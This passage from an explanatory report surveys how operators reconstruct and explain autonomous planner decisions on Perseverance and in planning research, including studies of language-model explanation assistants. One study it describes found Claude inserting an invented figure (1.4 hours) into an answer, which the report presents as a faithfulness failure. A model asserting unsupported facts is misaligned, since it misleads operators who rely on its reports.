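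Operators are unlikely to catch this by counting completed activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports that the planner raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%, and a gain that size could easily hide a loss of 20 minutes a sol. A better check is to compare the heater's warm-up time on this sol with its warm-up time 50 sols ago from the same starting temperature.

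For many health checks, operators mainly need to know what the spacecraft did. A power engineer can't tell whether the battery is lower than it should be without knowing whether the rover drove for one hour or two. Rossi and colleagues found that once operators have reconstructed which activities ran, the planner does not directly affect much of the remaining work, such as checking each subsystem's health.

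### From telemetry to the as-run plan

Before Perseverance had an onboard planner, its operators could use the approved plan as a good enough guide to what the rover had done. According to Connell and colleagues, the schedule the rover follows can now differ greatly from the one made on the ground, so the team needed new software to reconstruct the schedule it followed.

The rover sends back a data product called PlanSummary, a snapshot of the whole schedule that includes the status of each activity and the conditions at the start and end of the run. It can't send every step of the planner's work because that would use too much data volume. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per sol, and each run goes through many intermediate versions of the schedule.

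Software on the ground extracts these snapshots from the telemetry, the stream of measurements and event records from the rover. It rebuilds the successive schedules and matches them with the plan operators sent. Operators can then use the SP Dashboard to see how the schedule changed through the day, along with diagnostic data and the settings they gave each activity.

Another program, AutoRML, produces the as-run plan. It copies the plan the team approved and changes the times to match the latest data from the rover. The result opens in COCPIT, so people can read it in the same form as the original.

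The name "as-run" is slightly misleading because the downlinked data include both what has already happened and the planner's forecast for the rest of the schedule. If the rover last sent data at 16:00, the as-run plan can only show a forecast for an image scheduled for 17:00.

The team also uses the as-run plan to prepare for the next sol. The plan gives the power model a record of which equipment drew power and when, and it gives SSim the last known state of the schedule. A mistake in the reconstruction could therefore carry over into the next forecast.

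For about the first six months, the mission had a specialist, the OBP Chair (after "onboard planner"), who produced the as-run plan and helped colleagues interpret the planner's behaviour. According to Waldram, the role was intended to be temporary, and other engineers then shared the work. Rossi and colleagues recommend that future missions include an "autonomy engineer" in both uplink and downlink, because people analysing the data need to understand both the planner and what the uplink team intended.

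### A drive that starts early

In an invented case, operators expect remote sensing to run from 11:30 to 12:30 and a drive to start at 12:30. The drive can start any time from 12:00, once the remote sensing has finished and the driving mechanisms are warm. On Mars, the remote sensing ends 20 minutes early, at 12:10, and the drive starts at 12:18.

| Question | Where operators can find the answer |
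|---|---|
| When did each activity run, and did it succeed? | Event records and the as-run plan |
| When did the planner expect the drive to start, before and after 12:10? | Successive schedule snapshots |
| Was the drive allowed to start before 12:30? | The plan file that operators sent |
| Why did it start at 12:18 and not 12:10? | Temperature readings and heating times |
| Would it have started at 12:10 if the mechanisms had been warm? | A new run of the software with different temperatures |

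Operators learn what happened from the answers to the first two questions. The answers may also suggest a reason, since the schedule changed just after the remote sensing ended, but they don't explain the eight-minute wait. The scheduler's computing time is unlikely to have caused the wait, because a run normally takes seconds. If the temperature readings show that the mechanisms became warm enough at 12:18, heating is a much better explanation.

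Operators may also want to know whether the planner or the separate plan controller set the drive's 12:18 start. If the schedule made at 12:10 puts the drive at 12:18, the planner set that time. If it puts the drive at 12:25, the planner had allowed more time for heating than was needed, and the controller started the drive once the mechanisms were warm.

JPL engineers can use a diagnostic tool called test_gen to examine one of the planner's own decisions. Reich and Chien explain that it reruns the onboard scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight and produces a full trace of the scheduling steps. It also rebuilds the planner's timelines for energy, peak power and equipment use. Engineers can recover details that the rover never sent if they have the right starting conditions.

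Even a full trace may not reveal the problem that operators need to fix. It might show that the planner left out an activity because the heating would have taken too long, when the real problem was a mistake in the heating data it was given. Waldram lists six incident reports about failed activities and attributes most of them to causes outside the onboard planner's software. Three and a half are attributed to flaws in the heating information, one to a process on the ground, and one and a half to the software (the halves presumably reflect an incident with two causes).

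### Matching a flight to simulated outcomes

JPL researchers have also designed tools for future deep-space missions, using an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton as their test case. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) assumes that operators will simulate a plan thousands of times before sending it. The software groups similar outcomes, and after the flight, operators select the group that best matches what the spacecraft did.

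Suppose operators simulate a flyby of Triton 1,000 times. In 700 runs, the spacecraft maps the surface, finds nothing unusual and finishes with its battery 60 to 70% full. In the other 300, it detects a plume of gas and dust, takes extra images and finishes with 40 to 50%. The real spacecraft finds no plume and finishes with 48%. This is well below the level in the 700 runs where the spacecraft did the same things, so engineers should look for a power fault. Comparing the result with all 1,000 runs would miss the problem, because 48% is normal for the runs with a plume.

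The same design lets operators filter the event records for events that the simulations did not predict, and for predicted events that did not happen. This is a good way to find hidden faults, but a match does not establish why the planner made a decision. An image might be missing from one simulation because the battery was low, and from another because the camera reset and there was no time left. Grouping the runs by fault would separate these cases, but operators would still need evidence of which fault had occurred.

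The method also depends on simulating many possible outcomes. Perseverance's team simulates only the most likely sol, so when the real sol goes differently, there may be no simulated sol that matches it.

A later design, the Plan Reconstruction tool, relies less on these simulations. It can show when each task started and ended, and replay how the plan changed, using event records that the spacecraft already sends. It also compares the planner's predictions of battery charge and other resources with the actual values.

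The tool estimates the actual values with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement and gives more weight to the less uncertain one. Suppose a model predicts a battery charge of 60%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a sensor reads 50%, with a standard error of 2. The weights are proportional to 1/4² and 1/2², so the reading counts four times as much as the prediction. The estimate is (60 + 4 × 50) ÷ 5, or 52%.

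Rossi and colleagues also designed a Downlink Inspector to show why the planner scheduled a task at a particular time. It would display the task's priority, its place in the scheduling order, the times each constraint allowed and the other tasks that affected a resource. Crosscheck does something similar for Perseverance's ground schedule, and JPL lists it among the work the project drew on.

### Estimating what the spacecraft did not send

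A spacecraft at Neptune would have to send data about its planner over the same slow radio link as its scientific data. Castano and colleagues think it may be infeasible to send the spacecraft's full state every time the planner runs, so they propose using a factor graph to estimate the missing information.

A factor graph represents a large probability calculation as a product of smaller ones. Its variables are the things that operators want to know, such as the battery's charge at noon. Each factor measures how well the values of a few variables fit together. One factor might link the charge at noon to the charge at 13:00, and another might link the charge to a voltage reading. The probability of a complete set of values is proportional to the product of all the factors:

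P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ∝ *f*₁(*X*₁) × *f*₂(*X*₂) × … × *f*ₘ(*X*ₘ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the variables, and each *X*ₖ is the small group of variables that factor *f*ₖ depends on. The software searches for the values that best explain the measurements. The search is practical even for a large graph, because each measurement usually affects only a few variables.

When an unknown is a choice between alternatives, such as whether a sensor is working, the software keeps separate hypotheses and compares how well each fits the data. It can also disconnect a suspicious measurement from the graph to see whether everything else fits better without it.

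#### No plume, or a broken detector?

In the Triton example, software on the spacecraft looks for plumes in its images and arranges more observations when it finds one. If the software reports no plume and the spacecraft can't send back all the images, operators may not know whether there was no plume, the detection threshold was too high, or the camera was faulty.

Repeated observations can help, as this example with invented figures shows. Before the first pass, operators think there is a 90% chance that everything works, a 7% chance that the threshold is too high and a 3% chance that the camera is faulty. A plume is present on 40% of passes, and there are no false alarms. A working system detects 90% of plumes, one with too high a threshold detects 10%, and one with a faulty camera detects none.

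If everything works, the chance of a negative result on one pass is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.64. With the wrong threshold it is 0.96, and with a faulty camera it is 1. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.576, 0.067 and 0.03. Dividing each by their total gives the probabilities after one pass. For six passes, each negative result contributes another factor:

| Evidence | Everything works | Threshold too high | Faulty camera |
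|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| One negative result | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Six negative results, if plumes come and go independently | 42% | 37% | 20% |
| Six negative results, if a plume is always there or never there | 86% | 9% | 5% |

Operators can learn little about the equipment from one negative result. After six, something is probably wrong with it, according to the third row. But that calculation assumes that each pass has an independent 40% chance of a plume. If the site is instead active on every pass or on none, then after six negative results the site is probably inactive and the equipment is probably fine.

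The data are identical in the last two rows, so the difference comes entirely from the model. JPL's factor graph includes the chance that a plume appears or disappears between observations, but somebody has to supply that probability. A mission that had just started observing Triton would have little evidence for estimating it. Other measurements could help. For instance, normal brightness readings from the camera would make a camera fault less likely.

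### The planner's reasons or a likely story?

Engineers can reconstruct very closely how the planner made its decisions if they have the same code and inputs. If test_gen produces the same schedule that Perseverance made, its trace is strong evidence of how the planner reached that schedule. A different schedule probably means that an input is missing or wrong. Rerunning the scheduling code would not explain a decision made by the separate plan controller.

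A factor graph estimates the most probable values of things that nobody measured or that the spacecraft did not report. Even very good estimates could give the wrong reason for a decision, because the planner acts on its own estimates. Suppose the battery is really 52% full, but the spacecraft's software estimates 45%, and the planner drops an image to save energy. An operator who knows only the true charge will think the planner made a mistake, and needs the 45% figure to explain the decision. On Perseverance, PlanSummary's record of starting conditions helps provide this kind of information, and the Plan Reconstruction tool's comparison of predicted and actual values has a similar purpose.

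Errors in the models are harder to deal with. Perseverance's operators could get different answers about a low battery from the three power models that Hazelrig and colleagues mention. Rossi and colleagues warn that missions are less likely to adopt a tool if they have to build new models for it, so their Plan Reconstruction tool reuses the onboard planner's models. As a result, the planner and the tool explaining it may share the same mistakes. Measurements can expose some of these errors, but only for quantities the spacecraft measures and sends back.

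The planner's method also affects what kind of explanation is possible. Castano and colleagues use diagrams that link goals to actions, which suit planners that work explicitly toward the operators' goals. They found it harder to represent planners based on heuristics, or rules of thumb, because heuristics connect goals to decisions only imperfectly and are difficult to describe as causes. They suggest running the exact flight code as a black box instead, which represents the planner more faithfully but is much harder to interpret.

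Perseverance's planner relies on such rules. In the invented case, the software started the drive early because the rover was idle and the drive was ready. An operator might assume that the aim was to save energy or to let the rover go further, and either benefit might follow. But this goal-based explanation, though it sounds sensible, could mislead the operator about the next sol, when the same rule might waste energy.

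Heuristics may be less of a problem for Perseverance than Castano and colleagues' general point suggests. Its planner doesn't backtrack, so engineers can follow the steps and see which constraint ruled out each rejected time. They can explain the procedure accurately even when it has no clear connection to a goal.

### Which tools do operators have now?

JPL built the tools for Perseverance to use in daily operations, while those for deep-space missions came from a research project that ran until 2023:

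| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| SP Dashboard and AutoRML | In operational use on Perseverance, as of early 2025 |
| test_gen | Working diagnostic tool, described as part of the planner's test programme |
| Displays that match flight data to simulated outcomes | Click-through mock-ups in 2021 |
| Factor-graph inference | Research software in 2021, not yet connected to the operators' displays |
| Plan Reconstruction | Interactive browser prototype, in testing in 2023 |
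| Downlink Inspector | Research design in 2023 |

Perseverance's onboard planner is still in use, and *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, October 2026) describes the scheduling decisions it makes on the spot. In 2023, Rossi and colleagues planned to try their tools in 2024 with CADRE, a group of small lunar rovers, and in two other robotics projects. For now, the evidence that such tools work in flight comes from Perseverance, which has a simpler planner to explain and sends back far more data than a spacecraft at Neptune could.

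## What kinds of explanation has planning research devised?

Crosscheck and test_gen show how one scheduler reached its result. Planning researchers have also devised methods that work with many planners. The main ones compare the plan with an alternative the operator suggests, correct a mistaken belief that makes the plan look wrong to the operator, or identify goals that can't be achieved together. All of them can give an accurate answer without revealing how the planner chose the plan, which is a problem for an operator trying to predict its next decision.

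### Making sense of a plan or explaining a decision

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) distinguishes making sense of a plan from explaining why a planner made its decisions. Suppose a plan heats a rover's arm at 09:00 and uses it to take a measurement at 10:00. An operator can make sense of the heating once they know the arm must be warm before it moves. They still don't know why the planner chose to heat the arm in the morning, when heating takes longer than at noon, or why it chose this measurement over another.

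In a long plan, the purpose of a step can be hard to see. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to meet the evening peak, when the network is too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An engineer looking only at the afternoon would see no need for the change. In a short plan, the purpose of each step is usually obvious, and someone who asks about a step probably has an alternative in mind.

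Fox and colleagues also do not think it helps to translate the planner's algorithm into plain language. Many planners choose the action that most reduces a numerical estimate of the distance to the goal, and that estimate means little to a user. The researchers suggest that people who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they lack and believe the system has.

Some of the questions they list arise only while a plan is running, such as why it needs replanning. One way to answer is to keep a list of the facts the rest of the plan relies on. In their example, an underwater vehicle discovers 215 seconds into its mission that it can't travel directly between two points. The plan relies on that route at 401 seconds, so the software can identify the fact that changed and the later action it rules out. This method would explain only some of Perseverance's rescheduling, because the rover also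 reschedules when a timer runs out and nothing has gone wrong.

### Comparing the plan with an alternative

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions that people asked about plans, and about 90% were of this kind. Their method answers such a question by making a second plan:

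1. The user suggests an alternative, such as taking an image after the drive instead of before it.
2. The software turns the suggestion into a constraint, φ, and adds it to the planning model, Π (the description of the available actions, the starting situation and the goals).
3. The same planner solves the restricted model, Π × φ. Any plan for Π × φ is also a valid plan for Π, but it does what the user suggested.
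4. The user compares the two plans, then accepts one or asks another question, which adds or changes a constraint.

Krarup and colleagues wrote constraints for seven forms of question. These cover adding an action, leaving one out, replacing one with another, reordering two actions and changing when an action happens. To make the planner include an image, for example, the software creates a new fact, "the rover has taken the image", which only the imaging action can make true, and adds it to the goals.

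The method needs no access to the planner's internal workings, so *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) proposes building it around whatever planner an organisation already trusts. The paper's software checks each new plan against the original model, because users who have carefully verified that model won't accept an answer that is valid only in an altered one.

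#### What a worse second plan reveals

Fox and colleagues work through an example with two rovers, which have to analyse a rock, photograph a target and analyse some soil. In the first plan, which takes 53 units of time, Rover 0 analyses the rock and Rover 1 does the rest. The user asks why Rover 1 didn't analyse the rock. The software reruns the planner with a constraint that stops Rover 0 from analysing it. Rover 1 now does all three jobs, and the plan takes 63 units.

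The user has learned that the suggestion makes the plan ten units worse, which is a decent reason to keep the first plan, but not why Rover 0 does nothing in the second plan instead of taking over another job. If the user insists that Rover 0 do something, the planner sends it on a pointless drive, and if that something must be useful and not the rock analysis, the planner can't find a plan.

The actual reason is that Rover 0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover 1 carries a suitable camera. Both facts were in the planning model, but none of the comparisons showed them. Fox and colleagues had to work out the reason by examining the problem themselves.

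The comparison can be more misleading if the planner never considered the alternative. In an invented example, a scheduler like Perseverance's has two activities that need the camera mast. An image (priority 1, 30 minutes) can start between 10:00 and 15:00, and a film of dust devils (priority 2, 30 minutes) has to start between 13:00 and 13:15. The scheduler puts the image at 10:00 and the film at 13:00. An operator asks why the image isn't at 13:00 or later, when the camera would need less heating. When the image is required to start at 13:00 or later, the scheduler puts it at 13:00 and has to drop the film.

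The scheduler placed the image at 10:00 because that was the earliest permitted time, and it had not yet reached the film. The operator may reasonably conclude, however, that it chose 10:00 to protect the film. The next sol has no film, so the operator predicts that the image will move to the warmer afternoon, but the scheduler puts it at 10:00 again. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process.

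A second plan, made with the user's suggestion as a constraint, can also turn out better than the first. This can't happen if the planner always finds the best plan, because adding a constraint only removes possibilities. But most planners for complicated problems don't guarantee the best plan, so a suggestion may lead to an improvement. A worse second plan doesn't prove that the suggestion was bad either, because the planner may have missed a better way of carrying it out.

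#### The same question can produce different second plans

The result also depends on how the software applies the user's suggestion. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) shows this with a delivery problem. The plan sends two trucks to different towns with one package each, and takes 62 units of time. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they ask for truck 1 to carry both packages.

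If the software requires truck 1 to carry the second package and replans from the beginning, the planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. Requiring the loading to happen within a set time gives the same result. If the software keeps the plan up to the moment of loading and replans only what follows, truck 1 delivers both packages in 104 units.

Keeping the start of the plan can also leave unnecessary steps in the new one. In another version, one of the drivers begins a long way from the trucks. The second plan still includes that driver's 60-unit walk and takes 186 units, although the other driver could do the whole job. Replanning the parts before and after the loading separately removes the walk and brings the time back to 104 units. An operator who saw only the 186-unit plan would greatly overestimate how much time the suggestion adds.

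A planner can also satisfy a constraint without testing what the user had in mind. In a warehouse example from Cashmore and colleagues, a user asks why a robot doesn't pick up a nearby pallet. When the planner has to include that action, the robot picks the pallet up and immediately puts it down again, and another robot delivers it as before. The new plan is longer, but it doesn't show the user what would happen if the first robot made the delivery.

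Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter constraint that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. They tried it on a question about why a robot didn't prepare a particular shelf. In the resulting plan, a robot put a pallet on that shelf and then picked it up again on the way to the pallet's real destination. Users may need to ask several questions to get the comparison they want.

### Correcting what the operator believes

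A plan can look wrong because the operator is mistaken about the spacecraft. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of true corrections to the operator's beliefs that would make the plan look right. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define "right" as optimal, meaning that the operator can't think of a cheaper plan after hearing the corrections. If *H* is the operator's picture of the spacecraft, *E* the set of corrections and π the plan, the requirement is:

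cost of π in (*H* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*H* + *E*)

The software looks for the smallest *E* that meets it. In an invented example, a rover has to take a spectrometer reading as early as possible from 09:00. The planner heats the spectrometer for 40 minutes and starts the reading at 09:40. The operator doesn't know that the spectrometer needs preheating, and believes that its heater takes only ten minutes to warm it. The operator also wrongly believes that the arm can move during relay passes. The software tries the corrections in order of size:

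| Corrections | Earliest reading the operator would now expect | Does 09:40 look right? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 09:00 | No |
| The spectrometer needs preheating | 09:10 | No |
| Heating takes 40 minutes | 09:00 | No |
| The arm can't move during relay passes | 09:00 | No |
| The spectrometer needs preheating, and heating takes 40 minutes | 09:40 | Yes |

The explanation is therefore that the spectrometer needs 40 minutes of preheating. It leaves out relay passes, which don't affect this plan. This keeps the explanation short, and the operator also learns something that will help with later plans.

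The smallest explanation can stop working when the user learns more, though. Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a warehouse robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. A user who knows neither rule wonders why the plan includes tucking the arm. Learning that the robot must tuck its arm before moving is enough to make the plan look right. If the user later hears that the torso must be down too, the plan looks wrong again, because it has no separate step for lowering the torso and the user doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers it. A slightly longer explanation can include this fact from the start, so that no later correction makes the plan look wrong.

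The search can take a lot of computing. Three differences between the planner's model and the operator's beliefs give only eight possible sets of corrections, but 20 differences give more than a million. For each set it tries, the software must check whether a better plan exists. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest faster tests, such as checking that the plan works and that every action in it serves a purpose, but these don't guarantee that the plan will look optimal.

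*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a battery draining during a drive. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to solve every case. The work also questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

#### How could software know what an operator believes?

The basic method's least realistic assumption is that the software already has an accurate record of the operator's beliefs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that describing one's entire mental model would be cumbersome. Operators also can't list rules they have never heard of.

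Sreedharan and colleagues note that people's behaviour is evidence of how they would do a task, not of what they believe about the robot. Operators' past plans are therefore a poor guide to those beliefs. For example, a human planner who always leaves an hour before spectrometer readings may know about the heating, or may just prefer a margin.

Software can instead treat some of the operator's beliefs as uncertain. If it is unclear whether the operator has heard of the preheating rule or knows the heating time, the operator could have any of four pictures of the rover in mind. With *k* such uncertainties, there are 2ᵏ. The software can then look for one set of corrections that works for all of them, though some people will hear things they already know. The same approach would suit a plan approval meeting, where people with different beliefs hear the same explanation.

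The software could also ask the operator how much heating time they expected. The answer "none" would resolve both uncertainties. But answering questions takes time, and the team has only a few hours to finish a plan.

The assistive robotics work uses a language model to predict, from the wording of a person's question, how the person's beliefs differ from the robot's. An operator who asks "Why is the spectrometer idle until 09:40?" has probably overlooked the heating, but they may know about it and want to know why it didn't start earlier. The guess is worth making, but the software should check it before correcting the operator.

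### Finding which goals conflict

Scientists usually request more than a rover can do, so an operator often needs to know what they would have to give up to gain something else. MAPGEN's users had asked for help with these trade-offs. Eifler and colleagues developed a method that finds every minimal conflict between goals. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but if the operator gives up any one of them, some plan can achieve the rest.

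Suppose a rover has 100 units of energy. A panorama costs 50, a drive 60 and arm work 30.

| Goals | Energy needed | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama and drive | 110 | No |
| Panorama and arm work | 80 | Yes |
| Drive and arm work | 90 | Yes |
| All three | 140 | No |

The panorama and the drive form the only minimal conflict. All three goals are also impossible together, but that set isn't minimal, because removing the arm work still leaves an impossible pair. If the current plan contains the panorama and the arm work, the answer to "why not drive?" is that the plan would have to drop the panorama.

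A minimal conflict is a stronger explanation than a contrastive one because it covers every possible plan. A contrastive explanation would show one plan with a drive and no panorama, and an operator could reasonably wonder whether another plan would fit both in. With a minimal conflict, the operator can stop looking for such a plan.

Conflicts become harder to spot when they involve more goals. If the team also wants a weather reading that needs 15 units, the panorama, arm work and weather reading fit together at 95 units, but the drive, arm work and weather reading don't, because they need 105. The drive then belongs to two minimal conflicts, one with the panorama and another with the arm work and weather reading together. To add the drive to the plan, the team would have to give up the panorama and either the arm work or the weather reading, and the scientists would still make that choice.

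The goals can include preferences about how to carry out the plan as well as tasks to complete. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give the example of a delivery problem where the user prefers to keep a truck off a certain road and to send two packages in the same truck. These preferences conflict, so if the user asked why the plan doesn't avoid the road, their tool would answer that avoiding it would prevent the packages from sharing a truck. They say the method could help in space mission control, where researchers from different fields have different preferences and must all be satisfied with the plan.

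These answers omit the cause of a conflict. "The panorama conflicts with the drive" doesn't mention energy, so the operator can't tell whether a fuller battery or a longer sol would help. The later work by Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank on relaxing limits would show that the rover could do both with ten more units of energy.

The main obstacle is computation. Nineteen goals can form 524,288 possible sets, and proving that no plan achieves a particular set can require a very long search. Software can skip many sets, because any set that contains a known conflict is also impossible. But the number of minimal conflicts can still grow exponentially with the number of goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with 19 goals that has 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal ways to resolve them.

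Eifler and Hoffmann's tool can calculate all the conflicts in advance, so users get answers quickly. On a rover mission, those answers would go out of date whenever the battery forecast changed or a scientist asked for something new.

### Do these methods suit a fixed-priority scheduler?

Perseverance's scheduler places activities in a fixed order and never moves them, so it may fail to find a plan that exists. The three methods cope with this differently:

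| Method | Question it answers | Computation | Fit with Perseverance's scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | What would happen if the plan did what I suggest? | Usually one new run for each question | Good for changes of time, but the scheduler can't be forced to include an activity |
| Model reconciliation | What am I wrong about? | A search through possible corrections, with more planning for each | Poor unless "right" means "what this scheduler would produce" |
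| Goal conflicts | What would we have to give up? | Proofs that no plan can achieve certain sets of goals | Accurate about what the rover could do, but not about what the scheduler will do |

Contrastive explanation is the easiest kind to adopt because a scheduling run takes seconds and operators can already change a time window and run Copilot again. But they can't use Krarup and colleagues' method of making an image a goal, because the scheduler can leave out any activity it can't place. To explain why an activity is missing, the software would have to change something else, such as the activity's place in the scheduling order.

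This can be very useful. In the earlier example of the panorama and the dust-devil film, both fit if the film goes first, but Crosscheck's users would have to find that solution themselves.

Model reconciliation fits less well, because no correction to an operator's beliefs about the rover can make a wasteful plan look optimal. An operator may know every heating rule and still expect the scheduler to wait for a warmer time of day, because they don't know that it usually starts activities as early as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues note that model reconciliation could assume the person expects something other than an optimal plan. For Perseverance, the software could run the real scheduler on the operator's picture of the rover and look for the smallest correction to that picture that makes the scheduler produce the actual plan. That would be quicker than optimal planning, but it assumes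 that the operator can follow the scheduler's procedure in their head.

A method that explains goal conflicts would correctly report no conflict between the panorama and the film, because a valid plan can include both. The operator would learn that both activities are possible, but not why the schedule includes only one.

If the software counted a set of activities as a conflict whenever the scheduler failed to place them all, adding an activity could sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose the operator adds a ten-minute mast calibration, fixed at 12:30, with a higher priority than the panorama. The panorama no longer fits at 12:00, so the scheduler puts it at 12:40, which leaves the mast free for the film from 12:00 to 12:30. All three activities fit, although the panorama and the film alone did not. The software therefore could not assume that every set containing a failed set would also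 fail, so it would have to run the scheduler on many more combinations.

### Language models as interpreters

All of these methods need questions in a form that software can process, and most give answers that need rewording. Researchers have recently begun to use language models to convert the questions and reword the answers. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, covers a related use, in which language models help to write the planning model from a description in ordinary language. It recommends leaving the planning itself to verifiable software, partly because language models made too many mistakes. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but an operator who asks about Copilot's schedule still needs an answer based on what Copilot did.

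Fouilhé and colleagues built a system that answers users' questions about conflicts between goals. One language model classifies the question and identifies the goals it concerns. Conventional software then calculates the conflicts and the ways to resolve them, and another language model puts the result into words. The system also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of them.

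Before answering, the system restates its interpretation of the question so that the operator can check it, because questions that sound alike can have different answers. In the example with 100 units of energy, suppose the plan contains the panorama and the arm work. The system would interpret "Can we drive?" as asking whether the rover can drive without dropping anything from the plan, and would answer no. If asked "How can we drive?", it would answer "by dropping the panorama". An operator who heard only the first answer might give up on a drive that the team would have preferred to the panorama.

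The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Most errors were unnecessary requests for clarification, or cases where the system answered from the conversation so far when it should have calculated a new result. The second kind is more worrying because the answer may sound as authoritative as a calculated one.

Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the system's summaries were correct. A task with 224 conflicts needs summarising, but a summary can mislead by leaving things out. If a summary is accurate but mentions only one of two ways to make room for a drive, the scientists won't know they had a choice.

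*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) tests a language-model assistant that answers contrastive questions by rerunning the planner. The simulator is inspired by VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The rover has to drill at three sites and reach its destination within 24 hours, and its planner chose a route that takes 20.15 hours. If a user asks about visiting the sites in a different order, the assistant can force that order and report the result. In one test, the new route took 24.45 hours, which is over the limit.

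The assistant has access to the planner, its source code and mission documents. Its instructions require every factual claim to come from one of these tools or from the user's question, and forbid it to tell users what to do. Ho and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of factual claims that the planner's data and the tools' results supported. They tried four versions on 115 questions, using GPT-5.4 to write the answers:

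| Version | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Question only | 26.7% |
| Instructions, but no tools or documents | 56.1% |
| Planning tools, but no documents or source code | 72.6% |
| Planning tools, documents and source code | 90.9% |

The large gain suggests that access to real results improves accuracy more than careful instructions alone. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. It agreed with the researchers 87.8% of the time on a sample of 50 that they also judged, so the scores are reasonably credible but not exact.

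When the two models swapped roles, Claude's answers scored only 65.3%. This is much weaker evidence because GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers on just half of the sample. Still, the researchers found invented details when they read Claude's answers themselves. Asked how much time the plan had to spare, Claude added that one section of the route contributed 1.4 hours of it, a precise figure that none of the tools had produced and that an operator would have no reason to doubt.

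The assistant was most consistent when a question had a definite answer that it could look up or calculate. Rewording "How does this work?" or "Why does the path do that?" could change its explanation. For example, the planner picks possible drilling sites using a weighted sum of their expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value. The assistant sometimes gave this formula correctly and sometimes said that uncertainty was used only to break ties. A user would predict different sites from these two explanations.

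Even a perfect faithfulness score would not mean that the assistant had given the planner's reasons. In the scheduling example with the image and the film, "moving the image to 13:00 would lose the film" is faithful to the second plan, but it isn't why the scheduler chose 10:00. Ho and colleagues also told the assistant to avoid terms for the planner's internal workings, such as its reward function, to make its answers easier for scientists to follow. Answers that failed the faithfulness test concerned features of the planner that the retrieved documents didn't explain. With a scheduler as simple as Perseverance's, software could give the language model a record of each placement step, so the model would not have to guess the reason.

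## Do explanations help people in controlled experiments?

In the largest experiment on planner explanations described here, people who could ask about conflicts between goals found better plans in two of three tasks, but not in the third, a Mars rover task. Other planning studies measured how satisfied people were, or when they asked for explanations, but none scored people's predictions of a planner's next decision. Prediction experiments with other automated agents have had mixed results, and in one of them explanations sometimes made people's predictions worse.

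### Finding better plans

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), tested explanations that tell users what they would have to give up to achieve another goal. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. The three tasks involved a parent's afternoon of errands and children's activities, parcel deliveries by two trucks, and observations by a Mars rover. For each task, 50 people could ask questions about the plan and 50 could not.

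*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version of the study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes the rover task in more detail. The rover could visit four locations to take images, X-ray images and soil samples. It had limited power, storage and time, and could send data to a relay satellite only during certain periods.

Participants chose which goals the plan had to achieve, looked at the plan the software produced, then changed their choice and tried again. Each goal or preference was worth a fixed number of points, and participants with a high score could earn up to £2.50 on top of a £5 fee. Neither the planner nor the explanation software took the points into account, so participants had to decide for themselves which goals to give up.

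| Task | Goals and preferences | Minimal conflicts | p-value after 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parcel deliveries | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference between the two groups' average scores at least as large as the one observed, if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The group with explanations had the higher average throughout all three tasks, but in the rover task the difference was never clearly more than chance. People with explanations improved faster at first, and the others then caught up.

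Eifler and colleagues suspect that the rover task was complex enough for experience with the software to matter. They had invited people back from the earlier tasks, and among participants with explanations, those who returned did better than newcomers. But people who choose to return may be better at such puzzles anyway. The gap between returning participants with and without explanations is more informative. It was wider than in the full sample, but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

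Of the five outcomes an explanation might improve, this experiment came closest to measuring plan repair, because participants kept changing their requirements until they got a plan they wanted. Eifler and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that people understood the task better. That is plausible, but people could also raise their scores by acting on each answer separately. For example, someone who learns that collecting a soil sample rules out taking an image can drop whichever is worth less without learning anything about the rover's other limits.

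#### Who counted in the comparison

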